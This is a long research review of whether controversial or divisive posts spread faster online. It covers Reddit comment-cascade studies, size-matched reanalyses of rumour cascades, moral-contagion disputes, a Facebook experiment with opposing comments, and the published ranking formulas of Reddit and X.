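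Judging by the last column, that conclusion seems a little too strong. Knowing a post's true popularity gave the right answer 63% to 70% of the time, so the number of comments carries information about controversy. Better-liked posts tended to have more comments, so the posts with fewer comments were probably more often the controversial ones. If so, an investigator who treated an unusually large thread as a sign of controversy would have been wrong more often than right in these subreddits.

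The speed of early discussion was not much help either. Hessel and Lee measured the number of comments so far, the delay before the first reply, and the average delay between a comment and a reply to it, but adding these to the post's text and time improved accuracy only slightly. The words of the comments helped most. In AskMen, the full set of comment features gave a statistically significant improvement after 15 minutes, when a thread had about four comments on average. In LifeProTips this took 165 minutes, and in personalfinance there was no significant improvement within the three hours they tested.

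The shape of the comment tree was more informative about controversy than how quickly it grew. In five of the six subreddits, adding measures of shape improved a statistical model of controversy that already included the commenting rate, even when the model also included the eventual number of comments. The most useful measure was the tree's depth relative to its size in AskMen and AskWomen, and the average distance between comments (structural virality) in Fitness. Arguments on Reddit may therefore have a recognisable pattern, but it lies more in who replies to whom than in how quickly the thread grows.

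A detector also has to work in communities it wasn't trained on. Hessel and Lee tested a classifier that used an hour of comments. When trained on AskWomen and tested on AskMen, it was 55.8% accurate, compared with 65.6% when trained on AskMen itself. Guessing would be 50% accurate, so training on the other community removed 63% of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

Classifiers that used only the rate and shape of discussion generally lost less accuracy when applied to a community they weren't trained on. Between AskMen and AskWomen they lost almost none, and a classifier trained on Fitness sometimes did better on personalfinance than one trained on personalfinance, perhaps because Fitness supplied far more examples. But these classifiers were less accurate to begin with, so a detector based on rate and shape would give up some accuracy in familiar communities for steadier performance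 in new ones.

All of this comes from non-political subreddits and from posts published before March 2014. Political forums might behave differently.

Yu and Dhillon (2022), in *Deconstructing the structure of online conversations on Reddit*, used a much broader sample of 250,000 posts from 2018, 500 from each of 500 subreddits. They related the size and shape of comment trees to each post's score (upvotes minus downvotes), but did not classify posts as controversial. In their regression, doubling a post's score went with roughly 31% more comments, 22% more breadth and 11% more depth. An evenly split post has a score near zero however many people vote on it, so this pattern does not support premise B. However, a high score also partly reflects a large audience, and the regression cannot separate audience size from how favorably people voted.

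Negative wording had a smaller association with the number of comments. The most negative posts had about 15% more comments than the most positive, with the other variables held constant. Threads in political subreddits were not especially long either, and those in sports subreddits had about a third more comments. The median thread in the whole sample had six comments, so the threads Jasser and colleagues studied were very unusual.

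### Comparing cascades of equal size

Size is also hard to separate from speed and shape in the best-known finding that one kind of content spreads faster than another. Vosoughi and colleagues studied about 126,000 cascades of fact-checked rumours, spread by about 3 million people on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. Six fact-checking organisations supplied the verdicts and agreed with one another 95% to 98% of the time.

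False rumours spread more than true ones on nearly every measure. True rumours rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false rumour cascades (chains of reshares) routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True rumours took 20 times as long as false ones to reach a depth of ten reshares. False rumours were 70% more likely to be reshared, even after Vosoughi and colleagues accounted for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status.

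A false rumour is not necessarily controversial, since it may please everyone who reads it. The study matters here because of Juul and Ugander's reanalysis of its data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*.

A simplified example shows the concern. Suppose every cascade, whether the rumour is true or false, has either ten reshares and a depth of 2 or 1,000 reshares and a depth of 8. If 1% of true cascades and 10% of false ones are large, the average depth is 2.06 for true rumours and 2.6 for false ones. False rumours seem to travel through longer chains, but only because their cascades more often become large.

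To remove the misleading effect of size from that comparison, Juul and Ugander matched each true cascade with a randomly selected false cascade of the same size, leaving out cascades without a match. They then compared depth, breadth, structural virality and the time taken to reach given numbers of users. The differences between true and false cascades almost entirely disappeared.

The difference in size remained, because the method does not explain it. Ugander said in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* that a false story is more likely than a true one to reach 100 people, but that the two look much the same once they have. He and Juul describe false news as more "infectious", meaning that each person who encounters it is more likely to pass it on.

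In *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul explains why greater infectiousness doesn't necessarily change the shape of a cascade. In a simple model of contagion, events happen one at a time, and in each event someone who has the story either passes it to a new person or loses interest. Let p be the probability that the next event is a new share. In a very large population where anyone can reach anyone, p = R₀ / (1 + R₀), where R₀ is the average number of people each sharer passes the story to.

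A cascade that ends with s people, including the original poster, needs s − 1 shares and s losses of interest. The probability of any particular sequence of those events is:

p^(s−1) × (1 − p)^s

For a cascade of four people, that probability is p³ × (1 − p)⁴. The order of events and the random choice of who shares next determine the shape of the tree, but the formula gives every possible order the same probability. Raising R₀ therefore makes large cascades more common but does not make any shape more likely among cascades of a given size.

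Juul and Ugander also reanalysed the cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions from Goel and colleagues, and found that structural differences remained even between cascades of equal size. Petitions seem to spread by a different process, while true and false news seem to spread by much the same process at different strengths.

Later work found some differences between true and false rumours by looking at individual retweets instead of whole cascades. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) accounted for the total size of each cascade and found that a retweet of a false rumour attracted more retweets of its own than a retweet of a true one. The difference was larger deeper in the tree and shrank as the rumour aged. True and false rumours may therefore differ in who passes them to whom even when their cascades have the same overall shape, but researchers have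 to infer these links. According to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), the potential for error in the inferred links grows with the size of the cascade.

Matching the threads of Jasser and colleagues by size would make the two groups equally large, so it could not test whether controversial threads grow larger. It could still test whether they involve more distinct people per hundred comments, whether their trees have a different shape, and whether they reach their first 100 comments sooner than other threads that end up the same size. Some of the largest threads would drop out, including the 60,000-comment giveaway, because no thread in the other group was even half its size.

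If a suspicious post has a deep, broad and fast-growing cascade, all three traits may therefore reflect the cascade's large size, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. An investigator can check this by comparing the cascade with others of its size.

### Conspiracy and science threads

*Conspiracy vs science* (2020) compares the discussions that follow conspiracy and science posts on Reddit, covering more than 1.4 million posts and 18 million comments. Overall, the conspiracy threads tended to be larger.

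They also had higher structural virality, meaning their comments were more spread out along chains of replies. This may partly reflect thread size, since larger threads have room for longer chains.

Which of these threads counts as faster could depend on the comment threshold. If a few regulars respond immediately and then argue at length, a thread may reach five comments quickly but take a long time to reach fifty. People in a long exchange have to wait for each reply before answering it, so a deep tree may grow more slowly than a broad one in which dozens of people answer the post at the same time.

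The comparison also has two serious confounds. Conspiracy and science posts come from different communities, which may differ in size, in how often members visit, and in how much they like to argue. The communities also differ in moderation. Chen and colleagues found that 42.5% of comments in r/science and 47.3% in r/AskScience had been removed, compared with 5.8% in the general forum r/AskReddit. Heavy moderation can end a chain of replies before it becomes deep, which might explain the low structural virality of science threads. Matching threads by size would not correct for this.

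It is also doubtful that the study compares controversial posts with uncontroversial ones. A conspiracy theory may be welcome in a forum for conspiracy theories, where a sceptical scientific article would split the votes. The finding that certain communities have distinctive patterns of discussion is still relevant to detection, because it means that an investigator should compare a suspicious thread with ordinary threads from the same community.

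More recent work on Reddit has not filled the gap. *Topo Goes Political* (2025) is about detecting controversial political posts, which it identifies by their share of upvotes. It gives an example of a controversial post whose comments branch deeply, but one example cannot show whether such branching is typical.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) examines Moltbook, a site that resembles Reddit but whose users are AI agents. Across 1.5 million posts, larger discussions had a higher share of comments containing words of disagreement, with a correlation of 0.275. This correlation does not show that disagreement made the discussions grow. The study also estimated a slightly positive relationship between disagreement and upvotes, which goes against the hypothesis that argument makes discussions grow while upvotes lag behind. It identified disagreement with a word list because comments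 on Moltbook have no downvotes, and 63.8% of the posts had no disagreement words in their comments.

### How to test the premise directly

Premise B remains unproven on Reddit. The largest study supporting it used a rule that would make controversial threads look larger even if controversy had no effect, and the studies that measured votes on the post itself found that well-liked posts had larger threads. Those studies don't refute the premise either, because Reddit gives well-liked posts more exposure. A post with split votes might draw more comments per viewer but fewer overall because fewer people see it.

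A better test would give every thread the same number of chances to count as controversial. Researchers could wait until a thread had 20 direct replies, then classify it by the votes so far on the post and those replies. They would pair each controversial thread with one from the same subreddit whose readers largely agreed, and which had taken as long to get 20 replies and stood as high on the page. If the controversial thread then attracted more people, its size at the start could not be the reason.

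Reddit does not publish the history of its votes, so researchers would have to record them as they came in. That seems feasible, since Chan and colleagues tracked r/popular for about eleven months. But the recording would have to start when a post is new, because a post that has reached r/popular has already passed the stage when downvotes could have buried it. The researchers would also need to keep the threads that never reached 20 replies and count how many had split votes.

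## Evidence from other platforms and from experiments

Studies of Facebook, Twitter and TikTok cover far more posts than the Reddit studies, but few measure whether readers disagreed. Most look at a related property, such as anger, hostility to a rival group or moral language. Most also measure engagement, loosely defined as some total of reactions, comments, shares and clicks. A high total can mean that many people saw a post or that a few reacted strongly to it, and it doesn't show how fast the post spread. These studies can therefore support premise B only indirectly. Premise C adds that disagreement causes the spread, which is best tested by experiment.

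### Topics that grow quickly on Facebook

One large study does measure speed, though for topics rather than single posts. Etta, Sangiorgio and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Engagement Dynamics across Topics on Facebook*, collected about 57 million posts from 2018 to 2022 on 296 topics in the news. They added up the likes, shares and comments on each topic over time and fitted an S-shaped curve to the running total:

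f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(t − β)))

Here f(t) is the share of the topic's total engagement that had arrived by time t, β is the time when half had arrived, and α is the steepness of the curve. Their Speed Index is the average height of the curve over the period they observed. A topic that gained nearly all its engagement at the start would score close to 1, one that grew steadily would score about 0.5, and one that took off only at the end would score close to 0. Every curve is scaled to the topic's total, so large topics have no built-in advantage. The early-growth comparison by Jasser and colleagues on Reddit did not adjust for topic size in this way.

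Etta and colleagues compared the Speed Index with what they call the Love-Hate score, which uses two of Facebook's reaction buttons:

Love-Hate score = (Love − Angry) / (Love + Angry)

Topics that gained engagement sooner tended to have lower scores, meaning more Angry reactions. The correlation was −0.26 overall, −0.36 for politics and −0.45 for health. These correlations are fairly weak; at −0.26, a topic's rank on one measure accounts for only about 7% of the variation in its rank on the other.

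Etta and colleagues' controversy score measures tone rather than disagreement. A report of cruelty to a dog might get 1,000 Angry reactions and no Love, for a score of −1, although its readers all agree, while a post with 500 of each would score 0. If disagreement made topics grow quickly, the fastest ones should score near 0, and a correlation across the whole scale cannot test that. Looking only at scores near 0 would also miss some disagreement. When a post attacks immigrants, its supporters may click Angry because they are angry at immigrants and its opponents because they are angry at the author, so the post scores −1 even though its audience is divided.

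The timescale is also much longer than the life of a typical post, since most topics took between a year and a half and three years to gain half of their engagement. The Speed Index did not differ significantly between any two categories of topic, so this study found no evidence that political topics grew faster than topics in art, culture and sport.

### Attacks on the other side

Hostility to a rival group is much more strongly associated with sharing. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that referred to the political out-group. For a Republican account, these were words for Democrats and liberals, including politicians' names and labels such as "leftist". They then related the counts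 to shares or retweets, controlling for the account's following and the post's use of links, pictures and emotional language.

Each additional out-group word was associated with 67% more sharing on average, with 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. Each additional negative word was associated with 14% more sharing, and words about the account's own side had no significant association. Rathje and colleagues describe the 67% as an increase in the odds of a share, but their model predicts the logarithm of the number of shares, so the figure is easier to read as an increase in the typical number of shares. These results don't show how fast posts spread or how many people they reached.

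Counting out-group words does not distinguish attacks from mere mentions. One of the most widely shared posts in the liberal news sample announced that the House had impeached Donald Trump, and news like that would spread without any hostility. But each out-group word was also associated with about 119% more Angry reactions, which suggests that hostility played a part.

A larger problem is that Rathje and colleagues had no data on who shared each post, so they could not check whether the people sharing it agreed with it. When a Republican senator attacks Democrats, most of the people who see the post probably follow the senator and agree, so the post may be divisive without being controversial. If approval drove the sharing, the result supports the idea that divisive posts spread widely but counts against premise C.

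### Moral language and the letters X, Y and Z

Psychologists have also linked sharing to moral-emotional words, which express both a moral judgement and an emotion. Hendrix (2021) gives "evil", "punish" and "shame" as examples in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*. In 2017, William Brady and colleagues reported that each such word in a tweet about gun control, same-sex marriage or climate change was associated with about 20% more retweets. They called the effect moral contagion.

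Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the same method to six other collections of tweets. They also tested a deliberately absurd alternative, "XYZ contagion", which counts the letters X, Y and Z in a tweet instead of its moral-emotional words. The table shows the change in a tweet's diffusion (its retweets plus any copies of its text) for each additional word or letter.

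| Collection | Tweets | Per moral-emotional word | Per letter X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | +15% | +8% |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | −9% | +13% |
| Mueller investigation | 39,068 | +28% | +12% |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | +2% (not significant) | +1% |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | −11% (not significant) | 0% (not significant) |
| Women's March | 3,778 | +1% (not significant) | −11% |

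Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in two of the six collections, and the letters were in four. In five of the six, the letters alone also predicted diffusion better than moral-emotional words alone.

The letter Z is not a plausible reason to retweet a post. Length might explain part of the result, since longer tweets have room for more of everything. Burton and colleagues also ran dozens of versions of the analysis on the three largest collections, with different controls (including length) and with or without the most popular tweets. The typical estimate for the letters was still positive in all three collections, while the one for moral-emotional words was positive in two and slightly negative in #MeToo. Standard regressions on large collections of posts can therefore make a meaningless property look contagious. The finding on out-group words could have the same problem,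 because Rathje and colleagues used a similar regression, although their 67% is several times larger than any estimate for the letters.

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) replied with more data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. After publicly registering their method, they repeated the original study on 849,266 messages about topics including Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, the killing of George Floyd and pandemic masks. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more sharing. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found an average of 12% more sharing per word (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). The association also appeared when they used a language model, GPT-3.5, instead of a word list to identify moral-emotional content.

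This is a good answer to the complaint that the association is inconsistent. The association seems to be real on average, though smaller than the original 20%. This is a weaker answer to the complaint about causes. Registering a method in advance stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the result they want, but posts with moral language may still differ from other posts in subject, author or timing. Burton and colleagues had already argued that registration would not solve this problem, and the association they found with letters had also held in new data.

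Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) later re-examined the disputed collections, the three original ones and the six from Burton and colleagues, using a small language model to identify moral content. Their paper, *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, is a short note on work in progress. It reports a significant positive association in seven of the nine collections and no effect for same-sex marriage or the Women's March. Some of the estimates are surprisingly large. In the COVID-19 tweets, the estimated increase went from 15% with the word list to 235% with the language model, and in #MeToo a 9% decrease became a 92% increase.

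Changes of that size seem more likely to come from a difference in units than from better measurement. The word-list figure is the change for each additional word, while the language-model figure may compare a whole post that has moral content with one that has none. The language model was only slightly more accurate than the word lists. In a test against human judgements, it was right 72% of the time and the word lists 68% to 70%.

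The effect also seems to depend on the subject. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025), a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when a controversy centred on the conduct of individuals. The effect was weaker when the controversy concerned a structural problem of governance, and it could reverse once the analysis accounted for highly active users.

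This research suggests that some of the language that divisive campaigns use is associated with modestly more sharing. It doesn't show that controversial posts spread further, because none of it measures disagreement. A tweet that condemns a murderer, for example, may be full of moral-emotional words without anyone disagreeing with it.

### Solidarity after political shocks

Hostile posts do not always get partisans the most engagement. In July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and eight days later Joe Biden ended his campaign for re-election. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) analysed 62,118 Facebook posts from that month by 484 accounts belonging to American politicians, commentators and partisan news outlets. GPT-4o, a language model, classified each post by whether it expressed solidarity with the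 account's own side and whether it expressed hostility to the other. The table shows how much more engagement posts with each quality received than posts without it.

| Period | Republican solidarity | Republican hostility | Democratic solidarity | Democratic hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–12 July, before the shooting | 36% | 43% | 20% | 46% |
| 13–20 July, after the shooting | 53% | 20% | 3% (not significant) | 55% |
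| 21–29 July, after Biden withdrew | 26% | 51% | 91% | 79% |

In the first week, engagement on both sides was more strongly associated with hostility than with solidarity. Solidarity then became the stronger correlate among Republicans after the shooting and among Democrats after Biden's withdrawal. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* (2024) had tested for the same shift in Ukraine. According to Marks and colleagues' summary, it found that solidarity became a dominant predictor of engagement with Ukrainian accounts after the Russian invasion of 2022.

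Hostile posts still got more engagement than other posts in every period, and among Democrats the estimate for hostility was highest in the same week that solidarity led. The figures combine each post's reactions and shares, so they do not measure speed or reach. A surge of engagement after a shocking event may come from people rallying round their own side. In that case, a detection threshold set in an ordinary week would flag a good deal of sincere support.

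### Frightening videos about food

On TikTok, alarming content can draw a smaller audience and slower discussion. Shin and Chaudhary (2026), in *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers*, studied 97,234 videos about food and nutrition. They ran each video through a language model to identify those that stirred up unnecessary fear, for example by calling an ordinary food poison. Unusually, the study measured views, sharing and the pace of discussion separately.

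| Median | Fear videos | Other food videos |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,033 | 2,741 |
| Shares per 1,000 views | 1.42 | 0.61 |
| Time for half of the comments to arrive | 1.82 days | 1.03 days |

The fear videos had 62% fewer views, but the people who watched them were 2.32 times as likely to share them. A typical fear video would therefore get about 88% as many shares as another food video (0.38 × 2.32), although medians do not multiply exactly. An investigator who counted shares would see little difference between the two groups, while one who counted views would conclude that fear is ineffective.

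Comments also arrived more slowly on fear videos, with 45% posted within a day of upload, compared with 51% on other videos. Shin and Chaudhary call this persistence and suggest that platforms look for it when searching for harmful health content. They could not tell whether people kept returning to argue or TikTok kept showing the videos to new viewers.

Discussions under fear videos were more contested. Of the replies to comments there, 13.9% corrected a health claim and 9.1% escalated the alarm, compared with 4.4% and 1.0% under other videos. The study is therefore a counterexample to premise B, because the videos with more visible argument also had fewer viewers and slower growth. However, it covers only food, and the videos were selected by their tone rather than by whether viewers disagreed.

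Much of the pattern may also come from the people who make fear videos. After controlling for views, length, year and search terms, Shin and Chaudhary found that the share rate was 1.71 times as high for fear videos as for other videos. When they compared videos by the same creator, it was only 1.22 times as high, and the difference in the pace of comments was no longer significant. The same-creator comparison is imprecise because few creators had posted both kinds.

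### An experiment with a million Facebook users

In all these studies, the posts with more hostility or argument may have differed from the rest in other ways. They might have been about more important events, or the platform might have shown them to more people. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, avoided both problems by showing people the same post with different comments underneath. They worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, and proceeded as follows:

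1. In early 2025 they ran advertisements for racial justice on Facebook, which reached about 135,000 people, and collected the comments that those people wrote.
2. They chose one post, about environmental justice, and used 12 copies of it with identical text and pictures. On nine copies they hid every comment except two. On the other three they left no comments visible.
3. They advertised the copies to new audiences in 18 sets of postal areas. Within each set, Facebook's testing tool randomly assigned people to see the post with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each.
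4. Software hid any new comment at once, so that users could not influence one another.
5. They gave each version the same budget and told Facebook to reach as many people as possible, instead of seeking out those most likely to respond.

The advertisements reached 1,054,015 users in under three weeks. Facebook shows the number of comments under an advertisement, but users have to open the post to read them. The table gives the percentage of users who took each action when there were no comments, then the percentage-point change for each of the other three versions.

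| Action | No comments | Two supportive | One of each | Two opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any engagement | 0.485% | +0.047 | +0.062 | +0.087 |
| Opening the post | 0.254% | +0.049 | +0.049 | +0.048 |
| Reacting, commenting or sharing | 0.020% | −0.003 (not significant) | +0.002 (not significant) | +0.009 |
| Clicking the link | 0.228% | +0.003 (not significant) | +0.012 (not significant) | +0.034 |

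All three kinds of comment section made people about 19% more likely to open the post. The effect should be similar for all three, because nobody could read the comments before opening the post. Donati and Song found that opposing comments then raised interactions (reactions, comments and shares) by about 43% and link clicks by about 15%. Supportive comments had no significant effect on either. The opposing comments were no more toxic than the others on average, so toxicity does not explain the difference.

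This is the best evidence that disagreement can cause engagement, but the 43% increase was from a very low starting rate. Each version reached roughly 264,000 people. At a rate of 0.020%, the version without comments received about 53 interactions, compared with about 76 for the version with opposing comments, a difference of roughly two dozen. Under a stricter statistical test, the differences between opposing and supportive comments remained significant for both interactions and clicks, but some other estimates became less certain.

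The result for the version with one comment of each kind fits premise C poorly. A thread in which one person supports the post and another attacks it looks more like a controversy than one in which both attack it, yet the mixed version had no significant effect on interactions. People seem to have responded more to opposition to the post than to an argument between commenters. However, the estimate for the mixed version is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

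The extra interactions were also mostly supportive of the post. In a slightly different calculation, opposing comments raised all interactions by 0.0082 percentage points and supportive interactions by 0.0075. Donati and Song suggest that criticism may have prompted people who agreed with the post to speak up, though part of the result comes from their counting every share as supportive. Still, if criticism mainly prompts supporters to respond, it could make a post more popular without moving its votes closer to an even split.

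Displaying comments of any kind raised total engagement by 21% in strongly Republican areas and 13% in evenly divided ones. In strongly Democratic areas, the estimated increase was 6% and not statistically significant. Opposing comments had their clearest effects in the Republican areas, where they added 0.015 percentage points to the interaction rate, roughly doubling it, and 0.045 points to the link-click rate. Their estimated effects in Democratic areas were small and imprecise.

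At least two explanations fit that pattern. Conservative users may have liked seeing comments that matched their own views, or more of them may have opened a post they would otherwise have scrolled past. Donati and Song could not tell which, because they had totals for each advertisement but no records of individual users. They also could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of conservatism, because every post was progressive and every opposing comment was therefore conservative. A second experiment with conservative posts and progressive critics would separate the two.

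For premise C, the biggest limitation is that the experiment measured engagement only among people who had already been sent the post. Donati and Song paid for the audience and kept it equal across versions, so opposing comments could not increase the post's reach. They also hid all new comments, which prevented the back-and-forth that makes comment trees grow on Reddit. The experiment shows that visible opposition makes a few more people act on a post. Whether those actions bring the post a larger audience depends on how the platform ranks posts.

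### More engagement and fewer donations

Donati and Song ran a second experiment to test how the comments affected people's opinions. They showed 3,868 American survey participants three racial justice posts, again with no comments, two supportive comments or two opposing comments. Both kinds of comment made people spend about 40% longer on the posts.

Opposing comments also reduced support for the cause. Each participant had a chance to win $100 in a lottery and could promise some of it to Color of Change. Without comments, 73% of participants promised something. With opposing comments, that share fell by 5.3 percentage points (a 7.2% relative drop), and the average amount promised fell by about $2.60. Attitudes moved slightly away from the organisation's position, by 0.12 standard deviations. Supportive comments had no significant effect on attitudes or donations.

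The fall in donations did not differ significantly between the parties, but the emotional effects did. Compared with supportive comments, opposing comments made Democrats much angrier and Republicans less angry.

So engagement is a poor guide to whether a message succeeded. A campaign trying to weaken a cause could leave hostile comments under the cause's posts, which would raise engagement with those posts while reducing support for the cause. An investigator who saw the higher engagement might well conclude that the cause was gaining support.

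### How much disagreement, and from whom

Chen and Berger (2013), in *When, Why, and How Controversy Causes Conversation*, combined field data with laboratory experiments. They found that a little controversy made people more likely to discuss a subject, but that past a moderate level, more controversy made them less likely to discuss it. They attribute this to controversy making a subject both more interesting and more uncomfortable to talk about, with the added discomfort outweighing the added interest beyond that level.

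The balance between the two depended on whether people were anonymous and whether they were talking to friends or strangers. Discomfort probably discourages discussion less on Reddit, where most people write under pseudonyms, than on Facebook, where they generally use their own names. The level of controversy that produces the most discussion may therefore differ between platforms. Studies that only sort threads into controversial and non-controversial groups, such as the one by Jasser and colleagues, cannot show whether discussion declines beyond a certain level of controversy. If it does, a campaign's most inflammatory posts might draw less discussion than its milder ones.

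Mochon and Schwartz (2024), in *The confrontation effect*, reported that people engaged more with political content that opposed their ideology than with content that matched it, and attributed this to outrage. People who hate a post may engage with it in different ways from people who love it, so this finding could be consistent with the result on out-group words, even if those posts spread because like-minded followers approved of them.

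The comments that Donati and Song collected before their main experiment fit that idea. In strongly Democratic areas, about 10% of the people who saw the advertisements clicked a reaction and 0.8% commented. In strongly Republican areas, only 7.5% reacted but 1.3% commented. Supportive comments stayed at around 0.3% everywhere, so the extra comments in Republican areas were not supportive. The areas also differ in age and much else, so politics may not fully explain the difference. But the figures give some support to the earlier doubt about premise C, that critics may argue with a post without resharing it.

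Overall engagement was also about 500 times higher in the first round of advertising than in the main experiment. In the first round, Donati and Song asked Facebook to find people who were likely to engage, and there were about 10 reactions, comments or shares for every 100 people reached. In the main experiment, they asked only for the widest reach, and there were about 2 for every 10,000 people. Facebook's choice of audience probably accounts for most of this difference, which is far larger than the 43% increase from opposing comments, although the rounds also differed in other ways.

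## How ranking algorithms treat disagreement

Premise C is that disagreement makes posts spread on every platform. Even if people everywhere react to disagreement in the same way, it is true only if ranking algorithms also turn those reactions into a larger audience. Reddit and X have both published ranking code, and a split audience has nearly opposite effects in the two systems.

### Reddit's archived formula

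Reddit kept most of its code public until 2017. Blender, an open-source graphics project, reused the ranking functions, and its copy names the original Reddit file. For a post with U upvotes and D downvotes, the "hot" score is:

hot = s × log₁₀(max(|U − D|, 1)) + t / 45,000

Here t is the time of posting, in seconds since a fixed moment in December 2005. The sign s is 1 if a post has more upvotes than downvotes, −1 if it has fewer, and 0 if the numbers are equal. Newer posts start with higher scores, as Miller points out in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, and a post's score doesn't decay as it ages.

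A post needs ten times the net votes to rank as high as one posted 12.5 hours (45,000 seconds) later. mitodl's *Sorting*, notes by MIT developers working with Reddit's code, gives the same interval.

The formula uses net votes, so each downvote cancels an upvote. The table compares posts that were submitted at the same time and have 1,000 votes each.

| Share of upvotes | Net votes | Ranks as if older than the 95% post by | Votes needed to match the 95% post |
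|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 900 | – | 1,000 |
| 80% | 600 | 2.2 hours | 1,500 |
| 60% | 200 | 8.2 hours | 4,500 |
| 52% | 40 | 16.9 hours | 22,500 |
| 50% | 0 | 36.9 hours | No number is enough |

The post with 60% upvotes nets 200 votes, and the one with 95% nets 900. Their logarithms differ by 0.653, which at 12.5 hours per unit is about 8.2 hours. On a busy subreddit, that could easily separate the top of the page from the second or third screen.

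The logarithm also gives the first few votes a lot of influence. A post whose first ten votes split 6–4 nets 2, while one with ten upvotes nets 10, so the split post ranks as if it were 8.7 hours older. Many contentious posts would have ranked too low to be seen long before they could reach the 100 comments that Jasser and colleagues required.

The formula doesn't count comments, so an argument of a hundred replies under a post wouldn't move it up the page. This probably explains part of Hessel and Lee's finding that better-liked posts had more comments, since the posts they studied date from the years when Reddit published this code.

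Contested comments were at a disadvantage too. The "best" order for comments in the same file ranks them by a cautious estimate of their share of upvotes, the lower end of a confidence interval. A comment with nine upvotes and no downvotes scores about 0.85, so it would have appeared above one with 520 upvotes and 480 downvotes, which scores about 0.50.

### Reddit's current feeds

The archived code is a poor guide to how Reddit ranks posts now. Reddit has since introduced personalised recommendations in its home feed, so two people who follow the same subreddits can see different posts first. It hasn't published a formula for these recommendations.

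Chan and colleagues found that recent comments on r/popular posts were associated with a rising rank, which hints that Reddit may now count comments when it ranks posts. If so, an argument could lift a post that the old formula would have left where it was.

A study of Reddit posts from 2013 measures reactions to posts that the old ranking formula had already filtered by approval, so repeating it today might give a different answer even if Reddit's users hadn't changed.

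### X's weighted sum

X has no public downvote, and its "For You" feed depends on predictions about each viewer. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the version that X made public in March 2023. It gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts each time someone opened the feed. A neural network then estimated the probability that this person would reply to each post, repost it, like it and so on. The system combined the estimates into a score:

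S = Σₖ wₖ × pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of action k and wₖ is the weight that X gives the action. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5.

X released much more of its code in August 2026, including the current weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The 2026 figures in the table come from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's account of the code. Social Media Today lists the same main weights, with some rounding.

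| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weight of a reply had therefore fallen by 63% since 2023, while the weights of reposts and likes had not changed. To illustrate the possible effect, suppose the system predicts that 3% of viewers will reply to a reply-heavy post, 1% will repost it and 5% will like it. For a like-heavy post, suppose it predicts 1%, 3% and 25%.

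| Weights | Reply-heavy post | Like-heavy post |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (reply = 13.5) | 0.405 + 0.010 + 0.025 = 0.440 | 0.135 + 0.030 + 0.125 = 0.290 |
| August 2026 (reply = 5) | 0.150 + 0.010 + 0.025 = 0.185 | 0.050 + 0.030 + 0.125 = 0.205 |

The reply-heavy post ranks well ahead under the 2023 weights, although it would get less than a third as many reactions in total. It falls slightly behind under the 2026 weights, even though the posts and their readers are the same.

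Such reversals may be rare in practice. When Li and Gao put the new weights into their simulation of X, the order of posts barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995. However, their ranking model predicted only four actions, using 18 features of the account, the post and the time of day. X's own model predicts about sixty actions and may be much better at distinguishing an argument from a popular joke.

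A reply also isn't necessarily a disagreement. People reply to congratulate a friend or answer a question, and X's formula gives those replies the same weight as insulting ones.

### Who gets to see the argument

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's guide to the August code, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take a given action. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post already has, so the ratio between the weights doesn't mean that one report cancels 468 likes. X also gives rare actions larger weights because their probabilities are so small.

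Even a small chance that a viewer will report a contentious post can affect its ranking. If a viewer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the reply-heavy post, its score drops by 0.234, from 0.185 to -0.049. X places posts with negative scores below all the others. The post could still appear near the top for a viewer who is just as likely to argue but would never report anything.

X can thus show a provocative post to people who will argue with it and keep it from people who would mute or report it. Because the ranking algorithm chooses a post's audience partly by predicting how people will react, the same post might divide its readers under one version of the algorithm and please nearly all of them under another.

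A post's score also depends on the relationship between its author and the viewer. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the reply weight for an original post rises from 5 to 20 when the two follow each other. The reply-heavy post would then score 0.635 and the like-heavy one 0.355, which restores the 2023 order. The algorithm multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75.

X announced a boost for mutual followers in July 2026. *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (Ammon News, 2026) quotes X's head of product, Nikita Bier, as saying that the reply section felt like a "battleground" because friends had been appearing too rarely in people's replies. The change favours conversation between people who know each other, so a large number of replies is now a weaker sign of a quarrel.

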